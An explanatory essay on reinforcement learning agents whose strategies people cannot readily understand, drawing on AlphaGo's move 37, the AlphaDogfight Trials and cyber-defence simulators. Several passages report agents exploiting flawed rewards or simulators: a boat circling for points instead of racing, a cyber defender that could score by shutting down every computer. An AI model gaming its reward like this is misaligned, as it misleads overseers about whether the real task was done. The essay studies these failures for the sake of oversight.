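# Strategies that reinforcement learning agents discover and humans do not understand: the oversight problem in defence and security

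## What reinforcement learning is, and what it means not to understand a strategy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, often in a simulator (software that stands in for the real world), and a training procedure adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues point out in *Domain-Level Explainability* (2020) that RL specifies the problem and leaves the solution open, which is why its agents can outperform the experts in a field. For the same reason, an agent may settle on an opaque strategy, meaning a pattern of actions whose reasons the people responsible cannot state or check.

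Not understanding an agent's strategy is a practical problem in air combat, cyber defence and military planning. Oversight of an agent means people can approve it before use, correct it during use and account for it afterwards. The operator, the person who directs or supervises the agent, may have very little time to judge whether an odd manoeuvre is brilliant or faulty. Much of the best evidence about such strategies comes from games, because researchers can replay a game move by move and the rules determine who won. The usual example is a single move in a game of Go.

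### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. In the second game Lee placed a white stone at Q11 to claim the right side of the board. AlphaGo, playing black, answered with the game's 37th move at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone, which players call a shoulder hit. Players normally make this move closer to the edge, where territory is most valuable, and playing it on the fifth line from the edge seemed to let White take the whole side.

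Michael Redmond, an American professional and the match commentator, suspected that somebody had relayed the move wrongly. He thought P7 was more normal, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games. The blogger's own first impression was that the move actually played was a beginner's move. Lee left his chair, took at least 12 minutes to reply, and lost the game.

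Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. The estimate came from a network in AlphaGo that predicted the moves of strong human players (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). It measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won.

Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, also found move 37 odd. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board. That September DeepMind published long commentaries on the match by Fan and two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang (American Go E-Journal, 2016). In his commentary, quoted in Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), Fan compares the effect of the stone to an "invisible net" but admits that the move "goes beyond my understanding". In AI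 Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the preferred line of KataGo, a later Go program, makes one other exchange of stones first and then plays the same move.

How much the move contributed to the win is less clear. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats it as the game's decisive turning point. The *Stonefight* post cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and attributes his defeat partly to a shortage of time in the last quarter. Lee told reporters that he never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). AlphaGo's estimates reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game, and the post questions whether anyone other than AlphaGo could verify the human opinions.

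### How the agent learns

RL describes every task in the same few terms. The state is the situation the agent faces, here the position on the board. An action is what the agent does next, and the reward is the score for one step. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, usually as a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over time:

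G = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + ...

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9. The designer's choice of γ therefore affects how far into the future rewards still influence what the agent learns.

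The return, G, is what one run yields. The value of a state is the average return to expect from starting in that state and following the policy, or V(s) = E[G | s0 = s]. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also defines the value of an action, Q(s, a), as the return to expect from starting in state s, taking action a, and then following the policy. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

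AlphaGo's reward was zero on every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount (Silver, Huang et al., *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). A large win therefore earned no more than a narrow one. Scharre notes in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) that once AlphaGo was safely ahead, it played conservatively and let its margin stay small, which a spectator could mistake for weak play. The reward explains this habit, but it is much less help in explaining move 37.

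A neural network stores a policy as a large set of numbers called weights. AlphaGo's policy network took in the board much like a small image, passed it through 13 layers of arithmetic and produced a probability for every legal move. Its developers first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. Such a network contains no written rule like "prefer the third and fourth lines". If it follows that rule, it does so through the joint effect of its weights, and an engineer can print out every weight without learning what the strategy is. Andrulis and colleagues likewise argue that strategic agents in general encode their strategies only implicitly in the network, and that ordinary planning notation cannot represent them.

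Self-play is training against copies or earlier versions of the same agent. AlphaGo's policy network played against randomly chosen past versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. A blunder in a won game is therefore reinforced as much as the best move, and only averaging over many games separates the two. The procedure never produces or records a reason for a move, but it does produce strong play. Without any look-ahead, the self-play network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, while the best earlier networks, which learned only by imitating people, had won 11%. AlphaZero, a successor, used no human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started it from random play with only the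 rules. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and, once fully trained, lost none of 100 games against it.

AlphaGo used tree search to look ahead, simulating many continuations from the current position before each move. At every branch it followed the move with the highest sum of the average evaluation of the positions found beyond that move so far and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the probability that the human-imitation network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of each continuation using a second network, trained to predict the winner, together with fast simulated games. It then played the move the search had tried most often. A move with a P of 1 in 10,000 starts with almost no bonus, so AlphaGo can end up playing it only if the positions beyond it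 keep scoring well. The search can therefore override the habits AlphaGo learned from people.

In AlphaZero the search also serves as the teacher. A single network outputs move probabilities p and a predicted result v, and training minimises

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π is the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The network learns to reach the conclusions of the search without keeping the lines of play that led to them. This matters for anyone who has to review an agent. A search leaves a tree behind, and AlphaGo's developers could show, for a given position, the estimated winning chances of each move and the continuation the program expected. An agent that acts on its policy network alone leaves only the action and its probability.

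### Four senses of "not understood"

People who say they do not understand a strategy may mean that they did not predict the action, cannot say why it works, cannot check that it works, or cannot tell when it will stop working. Move 37 shows that one of these can be true without the others.

Almost nobody predicted move 37. Failing to predict a move is, on its own, the mildest kind of ignorance, since Lee's move 78 was just as improbable and professionals quickly recognised it as brilliant. Conversely, an operator who has watched an agent for months may predict its habits well without knowing what they are for. Andrulis and colleagues criticise research that judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict the agent, because this test assumes that the expert already knows the right action. They argue that making move 37 predictable would be far harder than the examples in such research.

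*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an account from DeepMind's staff in London, who could not explain the move and spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Fan's explanation and the published commentaries came later. They explain why the move is good in terms that Go players use, such as how one stone supports others. These explanations are not necessarily faithful, meaning that they may not match what caused the agent's decision. Fan could be right about the position even if nothing in AlphaGo's network corresponds to a net.

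Go players have also had ten years to learn from AlphaGo. Cerioli (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and found that sustained tension in elite matches, roughly the amount of unresolved conflict on the board, rose markedly after AlphaGo. Cerioli takes this to mean that people learned to handle more complexity. That may be right, but a record of moves cannot show whether players understood the new ideas or copied them. Andrulis and colleagues quote a leading player of the video game Dota 2 who said "we pretty much just copy now" about the style of OpenAI's agents.

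*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* argues that people can easily confirm that a superhuman strategy succeeds and yet never follow how it succeeds. This is partly true of Go, where counting wins is easy and shows that AlphaGo as a whole was stronger than Lee. But the wins do not show that P10 was the best point on the board. The best available check on that came three years later from KataGo, another program whose judgements people cannot fully trace. "Never" also looks too strong, because Fan found at least part of the reason for the move within seconds. Outside games, people may be unable to confirm even that a strategy succeeds, because, as Andrulis and colleagues observe, a representative test of a complex strategy in real conditions is often impossible.

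What people learned about move 37 did not show them where AlphaGo's play would break down. Three days later, in game four, the program held a strong position until Lee's move 78, replied with a mistake at move 79 and lost. Scharre describes a similar limit in OpenAI Five, a team of agents that won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games of Dota 2. When an audience chose a poor set of characters for the agents, the agents kept using familiar tactics that did not suit those characters. Researchers also had to rework the model by hand each time the publisher changed the game. An agent's win rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. In war the opponent has good reason to change those conditions, so this last kind of ignorance is probably the most dangerous of the four for a military operator.

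### Good strategy, exploit or error

Surprising behaviour can come from at least three sources. A good but unfamiliar strategy serves the intended purpose by means that people had not considered. An exploit collects reward through a flaw in the training set-up, such as a badly written reward or an unrealistic simulator, without serving that purpose. A plain error is a misjudgement that neither collects reward nor serves the purpose. In each case, an observer may see only an odd action.

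Observers of the match in Seoul had several chances to confuse strong moves with errors. Redmond at first took one strong move for a transmission fault. After AlphaGo lost game four, its lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the next day's outings while the team looked for bugs (IT Brew, 2025). DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an early AlphaGo move in game five "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative. One commentator compared move 48 of that game with the error of game four. AlphaGo won the game, but that did not settle whether the move had been good. AlphaGo's estimates of its winning chances are a weak guide in such cases, because an agent that misjudges a position will also misjudge its chances.

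Go leaves little room for exploits because the program trains on the same game it later plays, its developers know the rules exactly, and the reward is winning itself. A defence simulator only approximates the aircraft, the computer network or the enemy, and its reward is a stand-in for a military purpose that is harder to score. Scharre expects armed forces to trust an agent with an obvious advantage, such as quicker reflexes, more readily than one with a mysterious plan. But even an obvious advantage can mislead, as with an air combat agent that won simulated dogfights using head-on gunshots of a kind that pilots are not allowed to take in training because of the risk of collision. Whether that was a sound tactic or an exploit depends partly on how the simulator treated collisions, and a supervisor could not tell which it was from a recording of the fight.

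## How training leads to strategies outside human practice

In 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest between eight teams. Heron Systems, a small American company, built the agent that won its dogfights with head-on gunshots. On 20 August 2020, the agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. AI has advanced a long way since then, but the trials are still useful because the organisers and one competitor published enough detail to trace an unfamiliar tactic to its causes in training.

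### A goal without a method

In the trials the score was damage, however the agent inflicted it, and Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the rule. They built the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's agent. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line of its nose. The damage per second was

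D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. The rate is 1 at 500 feet, half that at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The formula has no term for the direction in which the opponent is facing, so a shot from the front scores as much as a shot from behind.

Fighter pilots learn to get behind an opponent and into the control zone, a position where the opponent cannot take away their advantage. Pope and colleagues built an agent with three separately trained policies for flying the aircraft and a fourth, the selector, that chose among them ten times a second. They rewarded one flying policy for pointing at the opponent from behind, and it learned to seek the control zone. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent from any side, and both learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. The comparison is not clean, because these two policies also started every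 training fight with one aircraft already in the other's sights, but it is still good evidence that a single term in the reward can determine whether a pilot will find an agent's tactics familiar.

Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for helpful steps along the way, such as reaching a good position. Pope and colleagues needed it because an untrained agent hardly ever gets its opponent into such a narrow cone, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the contest. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, they warn that shaping limits an agent's ability to find the best policy because the developer has already fixed part of the solution. They trained their own agents with a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and approaches the real one in stages. A developer who builds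 more human practice into the reward can expect more familiar tactics, but the agent is less likely to improve on that practice.

### The value of a sacrifice

An agent's choice of method also depends on how it weighs delay and chance. Suppose that a safe option pays 1 at each of steps 0, 1 and 2. A sacrifice costs 2 at step 0 and pays 10 at step 4 with probability 0.7. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the expected returns are

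safe option: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85

sacrifice: −2 + 0.7 × 10 × 0.95⁴ = 3.70

With γ = 0.9 the order reverses:

safe option: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² = 2.71

sacrifice: −2 + 0.7 × 10 × 0.9⁴ = 2.59

The preference switches at a discount factor (γ) of about 0.907. Two agents in the same situation with the same rewards can therefore do opposite things because their designers chose slightly different values of γ.

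Someone watching the first agent sees it give something up for no visible gain, and in three runs out of ten the sacrifice brings no reward. The observer cannot tell a calculated risk from a blunder without knowing the delay, the odds and the size of the reward, and training has merged these into a higher probability for one action. The best choice depends on the odds as much as on γ. At γ = 0.95 the sacrifice is the better option only if it succeeds more than about 60% of the time, so an agent whose simulator exaggerates the odds will learn to make sacrifices that leave it worse off.

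Pope and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. The policies that flew the aircraft made 50 decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds away kept less than 1% of its weight. The selector made ten decisions a second and discounted the same reward far less. For the flying policies, a slow manoeuvre that set up a shot half a minute later would have earned almost no credit in training. The discounting probably encouraged quick attacks, although the scoring rule encouraged them too.

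### Exploration and self-play

An agent can only learn a tactic that it has tried. Exploration means taking actions that the current policy does not rate as the best, in case they turn out better. Pope and colleagues used a method that pays the agent for variety. It maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

r + αH

where r is the reward, H is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible actions) and α sets how much variety is worth. Where no action has earned much, the second term dominates and the agent's choices stay close to random. Where one action clearly pays, the first term dominates and the policy narrows. Early in training, then, the agent tries things that a flying instructor would forbid as readily as anything else.

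A failure in a simulator uses up only computing time, and the agents failed often. At the first trial, in November 2019, they struggled even to fly the aircraft. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, recalls in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that in the earlier trials the company's agents flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations.

Human pilots explore within much tighter bounds. Training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, because of the risk of collision. The simulator had no such rules, and Dan Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager, said that both aircraft routinely broke them in the match against the human pilot. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, argued that the rules, though they would not apply in real combat, build habits that an agent can exploit. The Center for Public Integrity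 reports that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent, and adds that a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

Some of the practices the agent ignored were therefore peacetime habits and others made sense in combat, but its training did not distinguish between them. According to Pope and colleagues, a fight ended when an aircraft lost all its health or dropped below 1,000 feet, or when five minutes ran out, and they do not list collisions or debris as ending a fight.

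Exploration sometimes leads agents to strategies that people already use. By the second trial, four months into the programme, the leading agents were flying what pilots recognised as basic fighter manoeuvres, although the most advanced of the organisers' own agents had learned with no human input. An agent may well rediscover a human solution when the physics and the scoring favour it.

Self-play then improves the agent's play without human examples. The Applied Physics Laboratory's training software, the Coliseum, kept a store of earlier versions of an agent. The newest version played against them and met the stronger ones more often. When the newest version won a large enough share of its games, the software added a frozen copy of it to the store and repeated the process. DeMay and colleagues explain that the variety of opponents keeps an agent from fitting its play too closely to any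 one of them.

Heron trained its agent against a league of 102 others that differed in their rewards, how they controlled the aircraft and the design of their networks. Training took about five weeks and used at least 4 billion examples. An agent trained this way has adapted its tactics to opponents that no pilot has ever faced. A reviewer who sees only the final agent has no record of which opponents made each tactic useful.

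### Aim and tactics in the AlphaDogfight Trials

An agent can be precise enough to use tactics that people cannot carry out. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 400 knots each cross the whole scoring range, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in just under two seconds. To score throughout, a pilot would have to hold the other aircraft within one degree of the nose while facing its gun. This is too risky for a person, who would get a longer and safer shot from behind the opponent. Heron's agent adjusted its controls about ten times a second, which allows about 18 corrections in a single pass. The pass favours the agent if its aim is better than the opponent's.

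Banger had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course and had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. Heron's agent manoeuvred hard from the start of each fight to take high-angle gunshots, and won quickly as the two aircraft first met. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres. In the fifth fight, Banger turned sharply out of the plane of the fight, survived the first passes, and took the combat down to the minimum altitude. Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit the agents' old habit of flying too low, but Heron had spent the months before the final removing that habit. The fifth fight lasted longer, but Banger lost it, and did not fire a shot in any of the five.

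Several conditions favoured the machine:

- The agent received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. The organisers designed Banger's headset display to give matching information, but a person still has to read a display and turn it into movements of the stick.
- The gun was a cone that did damage by itself. The agent never had to decide when to fire.
- Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. This spared the pilot some strain, but it also meant that the agent's violent manoeuvres cost it nothing in realism.
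- There was one opponent, of the same type, and only guns.

Banger had one advantage over the agent, because he could learn from one fight to the next while the rules kept the agent fixed. The five fights lasted about ten minutes in all, which gave him little time to use it. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek restricted the result to "this limited environment".

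The contest's final between Heron and Lockheed Martin gives the best clue to how much of the win came from new tactics, because both agents had the same perfect information and both attacked nose-on. Heron won by 16 kills to 4. Bell attributed many of those kills to fractions of a second when Heron's aircraft had left the other's cone but was still aiming at it. The Lockheed agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, taking shots from the front and the side, although it also exploited ordinary positional mistakes. Two teams working separately arrived at similar attacks under the same scoring rule, so the attacks are unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

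Pilots already knew about the head-on shot and had a rule against it, and Banger said that an autonomous aircraft that took it would be welcome in a real war. Heron's agent was unusual in making it the opening plan. Its margin over Banger therefore probably came mostly from aim and information, which the tactic put to sensible use. The trials cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the organisers never added noise to the agents' data. A rematch with imperfect position data would have shown how well the tactic worked without perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues list among the unrealistic features of the result.

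Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second these differences accumulated, and some were enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places in training. Such differences make it harder to account for an agent's actions afterwards, because a replay on other hardware may show a different fight.

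AlphaDogfight is a good example of an unfamiliar strategy but a rather weak example of an opaque one, because people could explain why the head-on attack worked once they had seen it. They could not tell from the match whether it would work with real sensors, bullets and debris. Javorsek told Aviation Week that the event would be a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent "looked like something that was intelligent and creative". That impression may be a first step towards trust, but a pilot can also form it about an agent whose tactics fail outside the simulator.

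### Readable rules

The Lockheed agent's tactics, like AlphaGo's, existed only as weights. Each of its flying policies was a network with 12,288 units in its hidden layer, which converted the state of the fight into throttle and control-surface settings. A log of the selector's choices gives a partial view, since it records when the agent switched from seeking the control zone to aggressive shooting. But the policies' labels describe what the designers rewarded each policy for, and do not explain why the selector switched at that moment. Heron also had to study its agent from the outside. According to Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, the company analysed recordings of the agent's flight patterns and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find performance problems.

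Earlier work stored tactics in a form that people could read. In the 1990s engineers used a learning classifier system to find manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could keep manoeuvring after its wings had stalled. A classifier system consists of if-then rules. Each condition is traditionally written as a string of the symbols 1, 0 and #, where each place stands for one fact about the situation and # means that the fact does not matter. In an invented example, 1#0 could mean that the opponent is behind, at any range, and not closing, and the attached action could be a hard left turn. A genetic algorithm improves the rules by testing them in simulated fights, then copying, recombining and slightly altering the successful ones.

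*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) reports that the rules let the X-31 exploit its unusual abilities against a conventional fighter, and that test pilots judged the results favourably. The pilots objected that the simulated opponent followed a fixed strategy, so the engineers let both aircraft learn. Each side then developed interesting strategies, but the engineers found the results harder to evaluate. When both players improve together, the score between them may hardly move, and one player's rising score may only mean that the other has got worse. Biologists call this the red queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Self-play raises the same difficulty today, which is one reason the Coliseum tested new agents against frozen old ones.

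The engineers wanted the system to produce new tactics for people to study, not to fly an aircraft in combat. That made the pilots' task much easier than a supervisor's, because they were free to use or ignore each idea. Readable rules helped because an engineer can look up the conditions under which a manoeuvre will start, which nobody can do with 12,288 hidden units. They helped less in explaining why a manoeuvre works, because a rule pairs a situation with an action but doesn't include the purpose, and a long fight may use many rules in sequence. The pilots' most useful criticism concerned the opponent, and they could have made it after watching a recording, without reading any rules.

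### Use before understanding

OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2 by self-play, shows another way for people to catch up with a machine. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. One of its unusual habits was to give its supporting characters a large share of early money and experience, which human teams tended to keep for their main fighters. The leading player's remark about copying suggests that professionals took up parts of its style before they could fully justify them.

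Copying is a reasonable way to learn when mistakes do little harm. A player who copies a habit from the machine can try it in hundreds of games, notice when it fails and gradually work out what it is for, though it is unclear how much professionals learned this way. Armed forces could do something similar in simulators and exercises, but not in war, where there are few repetitions and failed experiments kill people.

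People can discover the limits of a tactic by using it themselves, but only if they are able to carry it out. Dota players can try giving gold to a different character, but no pilot can copy an attack that depends on holding a target within one degree through a two-second pass. Pilots can still learn to defend against such an attack, as Banger began to do in the fifth fight.

### Air combat tactics in 2025 and 2026

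Researchers now use RL to find tactics for whole groups of aircraft. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two types of simulated fighter, one more agile and armed with rockets, the other slower but with a longer-range cannon. Each type has one policy for fighting and one for escaping, and a separate commander policy decides which one each aircraft follows. The policies train on increasingly hard scenarios and then in a league, much as Heron's agent did. The aim is to explore possible courses of action cheaply and safely before anyone tries them.

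Selmonaj and colleagues argue that splitting the agent into levels makes it easier to explain, because an analyst can examine the commander and the individual pilots separately. The analyst can see that the commander ordered an aircraft to escape, but the reasons for the order remain in the commander's weights. The simulator also gives the agents perfect information and keeps every aircraft at a constant altitude, so it cannot reproduce the out-of-plane turn that kept Banger alive in the last fight. A tactic that wins in this simulator may have an obvious counter in three dimensions.

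Learned manoeuvres have also surprised people in real aircraft. In 2025 the US Air Force's test pilot school and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, then let them fly a modified F-16 against simulated missiles. Most of the evasions were of familiar kinds, but Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that some were not techniques a fighter pilot would necessarily recognise. In one case, where a pilot would turn left by banking left and pulling back on the stick, the agent banked right and pushed the stick forward. This also took the aircraft left, but it lifted the crew out of their seats. The agent then dived. People tolerate such negative forces badly, so human pilots have good reason to avoid the manoeuvre, but the forces do not affect an agent. The project set out to test whether learned behaviour would carry over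 from simulation to flight, and the participants agreed that it did. The flights were not designed to test whether banking this way is a good way to escape a missile.

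## Tactics that exploit a faulty reward or simulator

The missile-evasion agents flew in a real F-16, where tactics that conflicted with real physics could fail. Most RL agents never leave the simulator, where exploiting a flaw in the reward or the simulator can look like success. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a badly written reward, in which an agent rewarded for keeping malware off every computer could succeed by turning all the computers off.

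### Measured and intended return

Training maximises the return that the simulator computes. The designers care about the return that a correct reward would yield in the real world, which nobody computes. For any policy π,

measured(π) = intended(π) + error(π)

The training procedure has access only to the measured return, so it favours any change that raises that measurement, whether the gain comes from the intended return or from the error.

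More training tends to widen the gap between measured and intended return, as a small calculation shows. Suppose measured return is the sum of intended return and an error, which vary independently across many candidate policies, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If designers pick the best of 10 candidates by measured return, it scores 2.18 on average, and half of that, 1.09, is error. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58 on average, of which 2.29 is error. The policy chosen from 1,000 is better on average, but the designers overestimate its return by more than twice as much. An RL algorithm gradually adjusts one policy instead of picking from a list, but it also selects for measured return.

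In practice, the intended return may even fall. Once an agent has found the genuine improvements, exploiting flaws in the reward or simulator may be the only remaining way to raise its score. Training will reinforce this behaviour as long as the error in the score grows faster than the intended return shrinks.

The sacrifice in the earlier discounting example would look exactly the same if its true chance of success were 0.5 rather than 0.7, but it would be the wrong tactic. Its value at γ = 0.95 would fall from 3.70 to 2.07, below the 2.85 of the safe option.

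Karl Sims described this problem in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), where he used a genetic algorithm, the method behind the X-31's rules, to breed simulated animals that moved well. He warned that the creatures would exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. He also had to stop tall ones from gaining speed by falling over. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there to hit them repeatedly, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

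Anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. A similar fault in a cyber defence agent is much harder to notice, because defending a network has no visible end point comparable to a finish line.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to detect and contain attacks on a network and repair the damage without step-by-step human direction. Researchers train these agents in simulators because an untrained agent could damage a working network. CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, is among the most widely used simulators. The survey *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) describes CybORG's simulation as a finite state machine, in which an action moves the system from one state to another if certain conditions hold. CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021.

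In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe the second challenge, CAGE 2, which their group created. The defender protects a factory's network of 13 machines in three subnets. Five are ordinary user computers. The enterprise subnet holds three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet holds three hosts and the server the factory depends on. The attacker starts with full control of one user computer, which the defender cannot take back, and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

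The attacker follows one of three scripts. In B-line, it uses prior knowledge of the layout to take the shortest route. In Meander, it tries to take over each subnet before moving to the next. In Sleep, it does nothing, which tests whether the defender reacts when there is no threat.

The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. It can wait, monitor the network, analyse one machine, or set up a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time. Remove evicts an attacker who has only ordinary user access to a machine. Restore resets the machine and works even against an attacker with full control, but it disrupts the machine's users. The reward for one step is

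R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

where h is the number of ordinary hosts under the attacker's full control, s is the number of servers under such control, r is 1 if the defender used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible score is zero.

These weights put very different events on a single scale. One Restore carries the same penalty as leaving a server in the attacker's hands for one step, while Remove carries none. Restoring an ordinary host incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids a penalty of 0.1 per step, so on its own it raises the total reward only if the attacker would otherwise have kept the host for more than ten steps.

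In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reran the evaluation of the winning defender, from a team called Cardiffuni, and tracked the true state of every machine. About 56% of the agent's actions were Removes, but only about one Remove in 200 targeted a machine where it could evict an attacker. Kiely and colleagues, working from counts of actions, had described what appears to be the same agent as following a highly effective strategy of analysing and removing. The reward gave the agent no reason to avoid needless Removes, but on a real network they could interrupt people's work.

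Some of the flaws lie in the simulator's code. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the CAGE 2 penalty, that the defender's observations missed some break-ins, and that one decoy, Femitter, could not be removed from a machine. Some of the strongest defenders relied heavily on Femitter. Kiely and colleagues attribute this to the decoy's success against the B-line attacker. That may be the whole explanation, but the bug could also have contributed, and neither paper tested this.

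The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has a larger network, a team of defenders and simulated users whose lost work counts against the score. Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited it in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), using the two defenders that researchers usually use as baselines, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The simulator deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty that the published reward tables do not list. These deductions make up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss. They also account for about 40 of the 51 points that separate the two defenders, so most of the apparent difference in skill is a difference in how often they use Restore.

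The audit also found a fault that would mislead a supervisor. A Restore takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any other order given to the agent during that time. Rice and colleagues wrote a scripted supervisor that could see the true state of the network and ordered Restores on infected machines. Against an attacker that concentrated on doing damage, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL took effect. The researchers first concluded that H-MARL was much harder to direct, but the difference largely disappeared when they made the supervisor wait until each agent was free. Scores also improved, by 173 points per episode for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL.

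### Five reward designs compared

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested how much the choice of reward determines what a defender learns. A dense reward, such as the CAGE 2 formula, combines many penalties and gives feedback at almost every step. A sparse reward gives feedback only in a few important states.

To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues counted the compromised machines at each step, taking the higher of the number during the step and the number at its end. They call this the ground truth score, and lower is better. They needed the count during the step because the attacker and defender take turns in these simulators. If the attacker breaks into a machine and the defender repairs it within the same step, the reward does not reflect the break-in.

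Their first simulator was Yawning Titan, where the machines form a line and every attack succeeds. The attacker attacks at 90% of steps, and the defender can scan, restore a machine or place a decoy. They tested networks of 2 to 50 machines with the attacker moving first, the defender moving first, or a random order. Their second simulator was MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2, with the B-line attacker. For each setting, they trained 25 agents and ran each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the average number of compromised machines.

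| Reward | What the agent receives per step in Yawning Titan | 10 machines | 50 machines | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.63 | 9.75 | 1.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | 7.47 | 26.76 | 2.77 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 0.85 | 6.58 | 1.35 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | 3.21 | 17.78 | not tested |
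| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine, and penalties for actions | 4.03 | 16.06 | 1.41 (standard CAGE reward) |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for keeping the network clean were clearly better. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these rewards found the best possible policy, and none of the agents trained on dense rewards did. The sparse negative reward failed because a defender that never loses the whole network receives no signal to learn from. Subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that it was never above zero, made little difference when the order of play was fixed, so the benefit came from sparseness rather than positive values.

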